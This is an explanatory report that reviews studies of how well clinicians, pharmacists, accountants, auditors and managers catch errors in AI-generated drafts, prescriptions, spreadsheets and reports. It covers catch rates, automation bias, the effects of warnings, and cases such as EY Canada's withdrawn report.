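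## Do clinicians catch the errors when they review a model's output?

How well clinicians catch a model's errors depends heavily on the kind of error. In one trial, clinicians removed 82% of the unsupported statements in a model's drafts but corrected only 27% of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. In another study, doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors in draft messages to patients. Most of the errors in these experiments were in words rather than numbers, so the results are weaker evidence of how well clinicians catch wrong doses and scores.

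### What a good test needs

To measure a catch rate, researchers need to know where all the errors are. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, a panel of seven intensive care clinicians reviewed drug regimens that four older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, had proposed for eight test cases. The panel found a median of 4.1 to 6.9 medication errors per regimen, depending on the model. These counts are useful for judging the models, but they can't be used to calculate the panel's catch rate because nobody knew how many errors it had overlooked.

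Planting errors solves this problem if experts agree that the planted advice is wrong. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, three doctors designed six cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with safe or unsafe AI advice on fluids and on drugs that raise blood pressure. Other doctors reviewed the cases first and agreed with 93% of the safety ratings. In the experiment, each physician examined a mannequin, and a researcher playing the nurse asked what to prescribe for the next hour. The AI was not a language model, but the setting was close to that of a real dosing decision.

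Reviewers should also have about as much time as they have at work, and see errors about as often. But to estimate a catch rate to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 96 errors (1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.1²), which takes 9,600 outputs if 1% are wrong. Researchers therefore tend to use far higher error rates than clinicians would normally see. Doctors saw errors in 22% of cases in one experiment described below and in 50% in another. If people check less carefully when errors are rare, catch rates at work will be lower than in these studies. However, volunteers know that a simulation can't hurt anyone, which may make them less careful than they are at work.

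Studies need a comparison group of clinicians working without a model, because they make mistakes too. Researchers also have to count the errors that remain after review, since a clinician can edit a draft heavily and still miss a serious error.

### Discharge papers for children

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), posted as a preprint in October, describes a trial that meets several of these conditions and involved real patients. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to receive either conventional discharge papers, which staff put together from standard templates, or papers drafted by a model. The model was open-weight and ran on the hospital's premises, and a clinician could edit each draft before signing it. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional papers and 58 with model drafts.

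The model made these errors itself; none were planted. It added 22 statements that the records did not support, and clinicians removed 18 of them (82%). It also expanded 22 abbreviations incorrectly, and clinicians corrected only six (27%). With so few errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 93% for the additions and from 13% to 48% for the abbreviations, but these ranges don't overlap. Clinicians caught 24 of the 44 errors overall (55%), which is far from the rate for either kind.

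A clinician who has just treated a child may notice an invented symptom, such as vomiting, because they remember the child didn't have it. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is easier to mistake for what the original note said. Some abbreviations specify numbers, such as QDS, which means "four times a day" in British prescriptions. If a model expanded it as "once a day", the sentence would still read normally, but the child's daily dose would be cut by three-quarters.

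Twenty of the 44 errors stayed in the papers, but the assessors rated none of the discrepancies in the final physician-facing records as seriously consequential. This is reassuring, though the sample is small. With no such cases in 58 model drafts, the true rate could still be as high as about 5% (3/n, where n is the number of drafts). Families in the two groups understood their papers about equally well. The trial took place at a single hospital and did not follow the children's health after they went home.

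### Why edit counts mislead

Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 model drafts (83%) but left 16 of the 22 wrong abbreviations uncorrected. A hospital that tracked only edits might take the 83% as a sign of careful review.

According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, studies of AI-drafted messages commonly measure message length and edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the message the clinician sent. Neither is a good measure of safety, because correcting "50 mg" to "5 mg" takes only one deletion, fewer than the dozen changes it can take to make a greeting friendlier.

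Heavy editing can mean that the drafts are poor. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors and compared AI replies with real ones. They concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the message themselves (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026).

Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study of 1,294 hospital stays in which GPT-4o-mini drafted half of the summaries for a clinician to review and edit before signing. A signature shows that the clinician accepted the draft, but not how many errors the clinician missed, because a reviewer who misses an error will still approve the text.

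Yesil recommends comparing the model's unedited drafts with the final records. A hospital can do this only if it keeps the drafts, and someone still has to check the patient's chart to find errors that appear in both versions.

### Messages to patients

Biro and colleagues planted errors in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, which *npj Digital Medicine* published in April 2025. They asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and edit them before "sending". Four replies contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

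- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors reviewing AI-generated replies missed two-thirds of the errors on average. Only one doctor fixed all four errors. Only five noticed that the reply about a child with ketoacidosis omitted the diagnosis, an error reviewers can catch only by thinking of the diagnosis themselves.

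The study also shows that doctors can edit a draft without correcting its error. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to address each error adequately, while seven to nine (35% to 45%) sent the faulty draft unedited. So for each error, at least four doctors edited the draft but did not adequately address the error.

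Ninety per cent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. They had some reason to trust it, since 14 of the 18 drafts contained no serious error. Biro and colleagues suggest that this reliability may have made the doctors less vigilant.

The study had no comparison group of doctors writing replies from scratch, some of whom might also have missed the blood clot or given outdated vaccine advice. It therefore measures how many of the AI's errors got past review, but not whether the AI made the replies worse overall.

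### Doctors who had studied AI's weaknesses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint by Qazi and colleagues (2025), describes a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically.

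Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional references. The researchers deliberately added errors to three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors and added none for the other half.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The scoring plan in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), gave points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, a final choice and the next steps. Doctors given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, and the others averaged 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors given flawed advice chose the right final diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage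 points.

These averages cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. It may have been smaller if some doctors noticed a mistake and then distrusted correct advice in the other cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the averages also include some doctors who may never have seen a planted error.

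The trial shows that doctors with this training were still vulnerable, but not whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. Both groups also had access to ChatGPT, so the trial measures how much wrong advice lowered scores. It doesn't show whether doctors with no AI would have scored above or below 73.3%.

### Pharmacists and wrong doses

Hospitals relied on second checks long before language models. Pharmacists review doctors' prescriptions, and two nurses often check a high-risk drug before one of them gives it. If two people check independently and each catches 55% of errors, together they miss about 20% (0.45 × 0.45) and catch about 80%. The gain can disappear if the second person sees the first one's answer and trusts it, or if both start from the same model's draft.

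Two recent studies measured how well pharmacists find prescribing errors with and without a model's help. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used 213 real prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital. Senior pharmacists had judged 62 of them inappropriate, 11 because of the dose. Two junior pharmacists each reviewed one half of the prescriptions alone and the other half with Qwen3-14B, a small open model. After two weeks they swapped halves. Ordinary software looked up each drug's code and added the official package insert to the model's prompt.

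Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, gave six pharmacists in Singapore harder cases. The 40 invented patients had a median of 13 medication orders each, compared with two drugs per prescription in Shanghai, and their cases contained 91 errors. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not retrieve reference material.

| Share of errors found | Pharmacist alone | Pharmacist with model |
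|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, all inappropriate prescriptions | 55% (34 of 62) | 98% (61 of 62) |
| Liu and colleagues, wrong doses | 45% (5 of 11) | 100% (11 of 11) |
| Ong and colleagues, all errors | 46% | 61% |
| Ong and colleagues, wrong dosing regimens | 52% | 43% |

Pharmacists working alone missed about half of the wrong doses in both studies. Eleven errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the Shanghai pharmacists had only one or two years' experience. Still, comparing review of a model's output with perfect human detection would be a mistake.

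With the model, the Shanghai pharmacists found every wrong dose and spent 1.12 minutes per prescription instead of 2.33. In Singapore, pharmacists caught 43% of dosing errors with the model and 52% without it. Ong and colleagues note that dosing rules vary between regions and hospitals, and that the model's training data was not limited to current dosing guidelines. The study had only six pharmacists, so this drop could also be chance, as could the overall improvement, which was not statistically significant.

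The package inserts probably explain part of the contrast. Without them, Qwen3-14B gave wrong dosing advice on 19 of the 213 prescriptions. With them, it made false statements of any kind about only ten, and eight of those concerned drug interactions. Models also improved greatly on medical calculations when they received the formula. But reference material doesn't always help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better in Singapore when the researchers connected it to a knowledge base.

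In both studies, pharmacists checked prescriptions for errors, with the model as a second checker. But the Shanghai study also includes a small test of whether pharmacists catch the model's mistakes. Qwen3-14B flagged 15 appropriate prescriptions, and the pharmacists dismissed ten of these false alarms but accepted five. They also dismissed one correct warning.

The study could not show what happens when the model misses an inappropriate prescription, because the model flagged all 62 of them. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may stop looking closely at prescriptions without a flag. They also point out that 29% of the prescriptions in their sample were inappropriate. If only 5% were, about 35% of the model's flags would be correct instead of 80%, and pharmacists would have more reason to ignore them.

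### How clinicians can miss errors and still do better with a model

Doctors writing notes also did better with a model in an experiment at a large South Korean hospital. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues had six emergency physicians write discharge notes for 50 patient cases, both by hand and by editing a model's draft. Editing a draft took 32.0 seconds, and writing a note by hand took 69.5. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that the assisted notes scored 4.38 out of 5 for correctness and the manual ones 4.20. The assisted notes also scored higher for completeness, 4.23 compared with 4.03, but the model's unedited drafts scored 4.34, so the doctors' edits seem to have removed some useful information. These ratings can't show whether a particular dose was right, and half a minute leaves little time to compare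 every number with the chart.

Human review can remove most errors when they are easy to see. *For the record*, a review article on AI note-taking, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This catch rate may not carry over to language models, because their mistakes tend to read smoothly, while older speech recognition often produces garbled phrases that attract attention. Omissions are particularly hard to spot, according to the article, as the doctors who missed the child's ketoacidosis found.

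Better results overall are compatible with a poor catch rate. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, gives a formula that helps to explain this:

error rate = R × (1 − A) + (1 − R) × (1 − p)

Here R is the chance that the clinician follows the AI, A is the chance that the AI is right, and p is the chance that the clinician is right without it. Suppose a nurse is right 80% of the time alone and follows the AI 70% of the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the nurse's error rate falls from 20% to 9.5%, even though the nurse accepts 70% of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, the error rate rises to 34%.

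In this formula, the AI helps whenever it is more accurate than the clinician. The formula assumes that the clinician follows right and wrong advice equally often, so a clinician who can tell right advice from wrong will do better than it predicts. Tajima calibrated part of the wider model on members of the public predicting the results of speed dates, and notes that researchers still need to test it with nurses.

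AI advice can help or mislead clinicians. Tajima cites an experiment in which 223 doctors and nurses judged whether moisture had damaged the skin around a wound. Wrong AI advice made them less accurate, while correct advice multiplied their odds of a correct answer by about ten, which would raise a 50% chance of being right to 91%.

### How far the results apply to doses and scores

None of these experiments put a wrong dose into a language model's draft and counted how many clinicians corrected it. Biro and colleagues planted no errors in doses or scores, the errors in Qazi and colleagues' trial were diagnostic, and the paediatric trial counted unsupported statements and wrong abbreviations. The pharmacists looked for wrong doses, but in prescriptions, not in a model's draft. This gap matters because clinicians worry about such errors. In interviews for *Intention to Use Large Language Models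 Among Clinical Nurses in China*, nurses who care for newborns were particularly concerned about doses and decimal points.

The closest evidence on scores comes from a radiology experiment that did not use a language model. Radiologists rate how suspicious a mammogram looks on a scale called BI-RADS. An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

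A wrong number can therefore mislead specialists in their own field. But doctors can recalculate a dose or a kidney score and get a definite answer, whereas a BI-RADS rating is a judgement about an image. Clinicians might catch more wrong doses than wrong ratings if they recalculate, and perhaps fewer if they only read the result.

Large errors are probably easier to catch, too. A pharmacist who knows the usual dose of enoxaparin would question 600 mg for a 60 kg woman. The same pharmacist might well accept 60 mg twice a day for the 80-year-old whose clearance a model had reported as 33 instead of 28, because that is the standard dose for her weight. The checking model in Shanghai would have had the same problem, since it had no data on patients' kidney function.

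To catch that error, someone has to look up her creatinine and apply the formula again. The nurses in the 2024 dosing study showed that clinicians can do such calculations, but those nurses were asked to work out a dose. A clinician who reviews a finished draft may never do the calculation.

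## Do accountants, analysts and bankers catch the errors?

Human review has a better-measured precedent in finance than in medicine. For more than thirty years, researchers have given people spreadsheets with planted errors and counted how many they found. A person working alone finds about 60% and a group of three about 80%, but nearly everyone misses some kinds of error. These experiments predate language models, but someone reviewing an AI-built workbook has much the same job of finding mistakes in formulas they didn't write.

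### Spreadsheets with planted errors

Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reviewed nine inspection experiments in which more than 1,000 participants in total found an average of 60% of the errors. In a 2004 study by Anderson, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors, and nobody found them all. More than 40% of the developers missed even the simplest errors. Seven errors had catch rates below 40%, and three had rates below 10%.

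Experience does little to help people find spreadsheet errors. Participants in a 1993 study found 56% of the errors, according to *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007). Certified accountants did slightly better than business students. Experienced spreadsheet users finished sooner than inexperienced ones but found no more errors.

Omissions are especially hard to find in spreadsheets, as they are in clinical notes. Panko writes that this is particularly true when the person who built the spreadsheet misunderstood the situation. That is a bad sign for AI-built workbooks, because misreading and poor judgement caused 85% of the strongest agents' faulty attempts in *MBABench-2.0*. If reviewers are just as bad at finding an agent's misreadings, most of the errors left in the best workbooks will be ones that people tend to miss.

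Groups catch more errors than individuals. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheets under the US financial reporting law of that name, cites a 1999 experiment in which individuals caught 63% of errors and groups of three caught 83%. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) attributes the gain to pooling the errors each member had already found, since the group discussion found no new ones. Its researchers pooled the results of every possible trio of their own participants and got a similar figure, 81%.

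If three people each caught 63% of errors and missed errors independently, together they would catch 95% (1 − 0.37³). The real figure is lower because people tend to miss the same errors. Suppose half of the errors are easy, with a catch rate of 95%, and half are hard, with a catch rate of 31%. One person then catches 63% on average, while three people catch nearly all the easy errors and 67% of the hard ones, or about 84% overall. Most of the gain is in the hard errors, as *Thinking is Bad* (2008) also reports for real teams.

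In 14 laboratory studies that Panko collected, people building spreadsheets alone, without AI, got 3.9% of cells wrong. If a workbook has 100 formulas, each with an independent 3.9% chance of being wrong, and one reviewer finds 60% of the errors, there is a 79% chance that at least one error remains. If three reviewers together find 83%, the chance is 49%.

Thorough inspection is slow, too. In the 1999 experiment, students spent about 45 minutes checking a spreadsheet with about 20 unique formulas, and they missed more errors in the longer formulas. At that pace, a workbook with 400 unique formulas would take each reviewer 15 hours, which could use up much of the time an AI agent saved. The students also knew they were looking for errors, so a manager who skims a workbook before a meeting will probably find fewer.

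### Errors that reached the news

In *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, Thorne and Collins (2026) analysed 121 incidents from 1995 to 2026 in a public collection kept by the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group. Ordinary mistakes in formulas, data entry and data handling account for 71 of them. In 1995 an accountant estimating a dividend for Fidelity's Magellan fund left the minus sign off a $1.3 billion loss, which moved the estimate by about $2.6 billion. In 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced that one wrong date had cost it about $92 million.

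Sometimes someone other than a reviewer finds the mistake. In 2026, Sutter County, California, received about $105 million for education when the state owed it $25 million, because a row in an Excel file had shifted. The county noticed the overpayment and returned it. In 2010, two Harvard economists reported that growth falls sharply once public debt passes 90% of GDP, and governments cited the result to justify spending cuts. Other researchers later obtained the spreadsheet and found that its averaging formula had left out five countries, which nobody could have seen from the average alone.

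The collection can't supply a catch rate, because an error that a reviewer stops rarely makes the news.

Thorne and Collins expect AI-built spreadsheets to repeat these failures. They rely partly on tests of older models, which handled simple tasks well but gave plausible wrong results on complex ones. Their argument about the pattern of errors should stay relevant for longer. AI may make fewer typing errors, but if it writes a wrong formula, it may repeat the error wherever it reuses that formula. Reviewers can often spot a bad cell because it differs from its neighbours, and Excel flags some of these differences. Comparing cells won't reveal the error if a model uses the same wrong formula for every month of a 120-month forecast.

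They also worry that the people in charge of a workbook won't understand it well enough to question it. In 2026 the Hobart Cup, an Australian horse race, was about 37 metres too short. The spreadsheet of starting positions had always needed an informal correction, and the staff who knew about it had left. If an AI built a workbook, perhaps no one ever knew that it needed correcting.

### Accountants and analysts who already use AI

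According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT worked with a company that makes AI-based accounting software to analyse hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms. They also surveyed 277 accountants in November 2024 and March 2025. Accountants who used AI closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economist's blog post, gives their closing time as about 14 days after the end of the month instead of nearly 22. AI use was also associated with a 12% increase in the number of different accounts in the ledger, which Choi and Xie treat as a sign of better reporting.

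Neither measure shows whether the entries were right. The count rises when a ledger becomes more informative by dividing payroll into wages, bonuses and benefits, but it also rises when a model scatters similar purchases across the wrong accounts. The firms had also chosen to use AI, so they may have been better run to begin with. Choi and Xie planned an experiment to deal with this problem and registered it as *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024). In the pilot, accountants randomly assigned to use AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately than the others. This is evidence that AI helped overall, but it doesn't show how many of the model's errors the accountants caught.

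The software attached a confidence score to its suggestions, and experienced accountants stepped in more often when the score was low. Murray (2025) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* that junior staff were more likely to accept suggestions even when the software had marked them as uncertain. But Choi and Xie, quoted in CFO Dive, also found that less experienced accountants may make too little use of the AI's suggestions.

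Even an accountant who uses the confidence scores carefully can miss errors in high-scoring transactions. Suppose the software gives low scores to 50 of 1,000 transactions, 15 of which are wrong, and high scores to the other 950, 10 of which are wrong. An accountant who corrects every error among the 50 catches 60% of all errors. The remaining ten have high scores, so the accountant has less reason to check them than if there were no scores. The field data can't show how often this happens, because a wrong entry that an accountant accepted looks the same as a correct one.

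The evidence on financial analysts concerns their forecasts. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) examines the effects of generative AI that the data company FactSet added to its platform in December 2023. Reports that cited FactSet used 26% more distinct sources, but their forecasts became less accurate relative to others. The decline was concentrated among analysts who covered complex portfolios, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day.

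A machine-learning program that used the same observable information showed no such decline. Xue and colleagues conclude that the information was sound but busy analysts lacked the attention to process it. The researchers could see which reports cited FactSet, but not which analysts had used its AI. A forecast can also turn out wrong without containing a mistake, so the result is at best indirect evidence about how well analysts check numbers.

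### Auditors who discount good advice

A reviewer can also reject a correct number. Suppose a company expects to collect $10 million of unpaid invoices, but an AI-supported analysis correctly estimates $8.5 million. An auditor who gives the analysis half the weight it should have will ask the company to reduce its figure by $750,000 instead of $1.5 million, leaving its assets overstated by $750,000.

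Researchers from the University of Illinois and Erasmus University Rotterdam tested this tendency in two experiments with experienced auditors in the Netherlands (*How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*, Moone, 2026). Before working on an audit case, some auditors wrote about their strongest professional skill and others about their weakest. The second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about their commute. Auditors who wrote about a weakness were more likely to heavily discount good AI-supported advice, and those who wrote about a strength relied on it more. The researchers suggest that many auditors who feel weak in AI skills are already defensive about such advice.

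Moone calls the effects strong but gives no sizes. The experiments also used good advice, so they can't show whether the more confident auditors had become better at judging advice or just more willing to accept it. An audit firm would want to know which before using the exercise, because auditors who accept more advice regardless of its quality will also accept more errors.

### Errors planted in budgets

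No published experiment seems to have planted wrong numbers in a language model's output and counted how many finance professionals caught them. The closest is *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March. The trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), dates the experiment to January 2026. Finance managers reviewed budget documents and human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, all with built-in errors. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had produced the documents, others that an "AI employee" had, and the rest that a human employee had.

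The main analysis covers 813 managers and scores their reviews with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Managers who thought the drafts came from an AI tool averaged 0.48 on a score that combines recall, the share of errors they caught, with precision, the share of their flags that pointed to real errors. So their reviews were far from perfect, but the score is not a catch rate. A manager could get 0.48 by finding 48% of the errors with 48% of flags correct, or by finding 34% with 80% correct. The score also combines the two professions, so it doesn't measure how well finance managers find wrong numbers.

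Changing the label made no significant difference on average. It mattered only for managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. Among them, calling the AI an employee lowered the score from 0.44 to about 0.37, a drop of 16%. About 23% of the managers in the initial survey worked at such companies. If the share was similar in the experiment, only about 60 of them saw each label, so the result needs repeating. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) is a summary from BCG, the consulting firm whose researchers worked on the study. It reports an 18% drop in errors found but doesn't mention that the draft found a decline only in this subgroup.

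In the comparison group, 98% of managers asked for extra review when there was no penalty for asking, and 45% did when an unnecessary request carried a penalty. If a company lets reviewers pass documents on freely, each reviewer may expect the next one to look closely.

Another experiment did plant errors in company figures in AI drafts, but the reviewer was also a model. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed 25 faulty drafts under each of several limits on how many figures it could look up. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. These results are not direct evidence about human reviewers, but this model could not spot the wrong figures without comparing them with the source.

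### What the surveys of escaped errors measure

The 62% figure from Macabacus comes from a survey of its own users. The company has 75,000 users, but Randall does not say how many replied. The figure covers people who believe that an AI-generated error reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year, so an error in a memo to one's own boss counts. Forty-six per cent answered "probably, but no one noticed". That leaves 16% of respondents reporting something more definite if the 46% is a share of all respondents, or about 33% if it is a share of the 62%, as Randall writes.

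In the same survey, 85% of respondents said they spend at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated models and content before it goes to a client. At the pace of the students in the 1999 experiment, a reviewer could check about 13 unique formulas in half an hour. Junior staff were more likely than senior staff to say that AI had made them more confident in their work (43% versus 29%). The senior reviewers' caution may help, but only if they have time to check the work carefully.

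The figure of about one in four comes from a survey by Workiva, which sells financial reporting software, of 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top executives. In Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), 26% of executives said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached external audiences or board members. FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* uses nearly the same wording. However, Lagonsin (2026) writes in *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds* that the audits found the errors before they reached those readers. That would mean review had succeeded rather than failed, but it contradicts Workiva's own account.

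Workiva asked about errors that an audit had found, which is stronger evidence than what respondents believe. But a company that never audits its AI output will have no such errors to report, so careful companies may look worse than careless ones. Neither survey can show what share of errors reviewers catch, because a respondent who knows of one error that got past review will answer yes whether colleagues caught 99 others or none.

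### The two meanings of $200 billion

In May 2026 EY Canada withdrew a report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes that it had published the year before. According to Information Age, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, concluded that AI had written parts of the report and that more than 70% of its 27 citations were invented or wrong.

The report's executive summary put the global market for loyalty points at $200 billion and said that 30% to 50% of points go unredeemed. A few pages later, the report gave $200 billion as the value of the unredeemed points alone. By the summary's figures, those points would be worth $60 billion to $100 billion. A reviewer could have found this contradiction with one multiplication and no outside source, but each figure looked reasonable on its own page.

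The citations made the figures look better supported than they were. The summary cited Forbes, and the later passage cited a McKinsey report that does not exist. GPTZero traced the McKinsey reference to an obscure financial technology blog, where it had appeared six months earlier. EY Canada said in a statement that it was reviewing how its report came to be published, but did not say whether anyone had checked the numbers. By then, The Canberra Times had used the EY report in a news story.

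## Why do careful reviewers miss wrong numbers, and what helps them catch more?

A reviewer could have found the contradiction in EY Canada's report with one multiplication. Careful people skip such checks for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. For example, a warning may make reviewers less trusting without making it any faster to recalculate a figure.

### Deferring to a mark that is plainly wrong

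Automation bias can lead people to accept a machine's output even when the correct answer is on the same page. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher reviewed a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise, alongside a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, worth 8, so the suggested mark was too harsh, while the others saw one, worth 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers told about half the teachers that the mark came from a colleague and the rest that it came from an AI system.

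The teachers then gave the mark they thought the work deserved. The last two columns show how far these marks were, on average, from the correct one.

| Suggested mark | Correct mark | Gap with "colleague" label | Gap with "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When the suggested mark was too harsh, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%, after statistical adjustment for differences between the teachers. Without the adjustment, the increase was 0.20 points, or 14%. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

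Goulas and colleagues suggest that people take strictness as a sign of competence. If so, reviewers may also be slow to question a cautious valuation or a low dose, though the experiment didn't test that. The researchers attribute most of the label's effect to teachers' belief in the AI's ability. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers rated the colleague as more able than the AI whether the mark was harsh or lenient, and they gave those ratings after choosing their own marks.

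The label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between subgroups are uncertain. Familiarity with technology therefore did not appear to protect teachers. Similarly, a 20-hour course on AI did not stop doctors in Pakistan from following mistakes planted in GPT-4o's output.

### Why patients' results may not expose the error

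Doctors see how their patients do, so they might notice when an AI's classification is false. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

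In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect on recovery. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating for both |
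|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Useful drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' own treatment decisions left them without some of the evidence they needed. Judging a drug requires comparing treated and untreated patients, but in the first experiment the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. The shortage of untreated patients isn't the whole explanation, because in the second experiment physicians left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, enough for a reasonable comparison, and still gave a useless drug an average rating of 47.

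A biased dose could escape notice in a similar way. If a model suggests a lower dose for one group of patients and a doctor always follows that suggestion, the doctor never sees how that group would do on the standard dose. Someone would have to compare results across many patients and doctors to find out.

The experiments don't show that doctors trust AI more than other sources. No group received the same labels from a human expert, and an earlier version with members of the public produced the same pattern without mentioning AI. In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI made no significant difference to how often they gave the drug. The physicians also knew nothing about the disease or how the AI had been tested, so following the labels at first was reasonable. Their ratings after 60 patients are harder to defend, although real doctors would also have had a medical history and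 test results.

### What warnings can do

Telling people that a model makes mistakes is easy and has some effect. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which people sorted tissue samples as healthy or diseased. In one version, a sample was diseased if dark cells outnumbered light ones. People could do this well by themselves, but an AI gave them advice that was sometimes wrong, and its errors always went in the same direction.

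In the first experiment, with 175 university students, the researchers told some students that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. These statements are equivalent, but emphasising the errors did more to stop students from following wrong advice. In the second, a general warning about errors and bias made people less likely to carry the AI's bias into their own decisions. In the third, the warning gave some protection, but people with AI support still made more errors than people who worked without it.

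That last comparison is less favorable to AI than most real ones, because the task was easy and the AI could add little. A model that is more accurate than its user could improve results even if the user ignored every warning. But the finding means we can't expect a warning to cancel the harm of wrong advice, even when people could easily see that the advice was wrong.

People also dislike warnings of this kind. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 and asked them to highlight the words they found helpful or unhelpful in sample notices. Respondents liked reminders to double-check results but not statements that AI makes mistakes. 70% of them already believed that it does so at least sometimes. The researchers, from Google and the Ad Council, advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings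 and to tell people how to check.

For numbers, such advice could be quite specific. A notice could tell a pharmacist to check the date of the creatinine result and the factor for women, instead of saying only that "AI can make mistakes." Kelley and colleagues also advise companies to mention that their models keep improving, because survey respondents liked that message. This is poor advice if the aim is to catch errors. The survey measured what people liked, and Vicente and Matute's first experiment suggests that people check more carefully when a notice stresses errors than when it stresses accuracy. Google also has a commercial interest in notices that leave users with a good impression of AI.

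### Calculating before seeing the model's figure

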